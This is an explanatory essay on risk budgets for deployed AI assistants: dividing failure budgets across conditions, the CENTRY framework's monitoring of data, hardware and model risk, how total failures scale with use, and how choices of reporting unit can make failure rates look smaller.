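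*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) works through an example in which a car's automatic braking system has a budget of one failure per billion hours of operation, a figure from aviation. The budget covers several conditions, such as sensor noise, and the calculation weights the failure probability in each condition by how often the car meets it. If one condition comes up in 1 of every 1,000 hours and gets half of the budget, the system may fail no more than once per 2 million hours in that condition. A developer could divide an assistant's budget among its uses in the same way. But this budget applies to each hour of operation, so the total number of failures permitted still rises with the number of cars.

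A budget matters most for failures that nobody should trade against convenience. *RADE* (2026) subtracts lesser failures, such as a weak answer that makes the user try again, from the benefit of use, but sets a separate limit on severe failures. Without that limit, more use could look better however many people got hurt, as long as the net benefit kept rising.

A serious argument against a fixed total is that it can push people towards something worse. Suppose the developer caps use at 50 million conversations a day, and the other 30 million questions go to web searches that lead to a dangerous answer 5 times in a million. Those searches would produce 150 dangerous answers a day, whereas the assistant would have produced 60. The cap would keep the assistant within its budget, but people would get 90 more dangerous answers a day. A regulator would therefore need to know how good the alternatives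 are before enforcing a budget by limiting use.

### The risk budget in CENTRY

The most detailed version of a risk budget is in *CENTRY*, by Bonny Banerjee and Geetha Raju. They define risk as the expected harm from an AI system over a stated period, and they set a total budget that the risk must not exceed. They divide the budget into three parts, for the system's data, its hardware and its models:

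B = B(data) + B(hardware) + B(models)

Nobody can observe these three risks directly, so a monitoring program estimates them from the system's inputs and outputs. After each interaction, it rates each part of the system from 0 to 1. If a rating exceeds a limit, the program changes that part, for example by blocking a data source.

The worked example is an assistant that gives clinicians information about medicines. A clinician asks about taking two drugs together, and the assistant replies that no special review or monitoring is needed. The monitoring program had put the probability of such a confident reply without a source at only 4%. It rates the data risk at 0.977, above the limit of 0.3, while the hardware and model ratings stay within their limits. It then blocks a doubtful source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant can give a confident answer. The program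 predicts that the data rating will fall to about 0.02.

Banerjee and Raju chose all of these numbers for illustration. They have not tested CENTRY on large AI systems or standard datasets, which they list as a limitation. Each guarantee they prove depends on assumptions that a developer would have to check, such as that the program's interventions reduce the risk. The three parts also leave out human oversight and the setting in which people use the system, so they account for integration and dependence only indirectly.

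The budget also has no separate term for the number of interactions. If use doubled and the new conversations were like the old ones, expected annual harm would double, but the ratings in the worked example could stay the same.

Scale does affect one of the guarantees, making it very demanding. Suppose a developer wants 99% confidence that all three risks will stay within budget through the next 80 million interactions, which is a day's use of the medication assistant if each conversation has only one exchange. In the simplest version, the remaining 1% is divided equally among the three risks and the 80 million interactions, so the chance of going over budget would have to be below about 1 in 24 billion for each risk at each interaction. The program would also have to estimate chances that small accurately, and developers face the same difficulty with failures too rare to appear in tests.

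### What if usage is secret or growth is unpredictable?

Companies often treat usage figures as commercial secrets and could fairly object to publishing an exact number of conversations. A range would be nearly as useful, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of failures in the audit. Given only a range of 50 to 100 million conversations a day, a reader could work out a total of about 40 to 390 failures a day, compared with 70 to 315 from the exact figure. The developer would have to publish the total as a range too, because anyone could divide an exact total by the rate to recover the number of conversations.

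Another option is to publish multiples of a baseline. A developer could state that the failure rate is 0.2 times last year's and that use is 8 times last year's. Readers would learn that the total number of failures is 1.6 times as large, without learning the failure rate or the amount of use. They could judge the trend, but a hospital could not work out how many affected patients to expect. The developer could give the exact figures to a regulator in confidence.

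Growth is hard to predict, but a risk statement can allow for it without a forecast by including a table of totals at several levels of use, like the one above. When a company announces a new user figure, a reader can find the nearest row.

The developer still has to choose the highest level of use that the estimate covers, which determines how long the statement stays valid. If use keeps growing eightfold a year, it will rise from 80 million to 200 million conversations a day in a little over five months. If it only doubles each year, that will take about 16 months.

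### Who chooses the unit?

A developer can make the same failures look rarer by choosing a smaller unit. Suppose that a conversation has ten messages on average and that each user has one conversation a day:

| Unit | Failures per million units |
|---|---|
| Message | 0.2 |
| Conversation | 2 |
| User-week | 14 |
| User-year | 730 |

All four figures describe the same 160 failures a day. A company that wanted to look safe would publish the first, while a critic would publish the last. The choice of unit can also make a system look as if it has improved when it hasn't. If conversations grew from ten messages to twenty and the number of failures per conversation stayed the same, the failure rate per message would halve.

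The developer should choose the unit for its failure rate and define a failure before the audit, then keep both the same from one statement to the next. As in aviation, the best unit is the one whose count most closely tracks the number of failures. For a chatbot, that may be a conversation. If the developer has a good reason to change the unit, it can publish the rate in both units for one period so that readers can connect the old figures to the new ones.

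A published total removes much of the temptation, because it doesn't depend on the unit.
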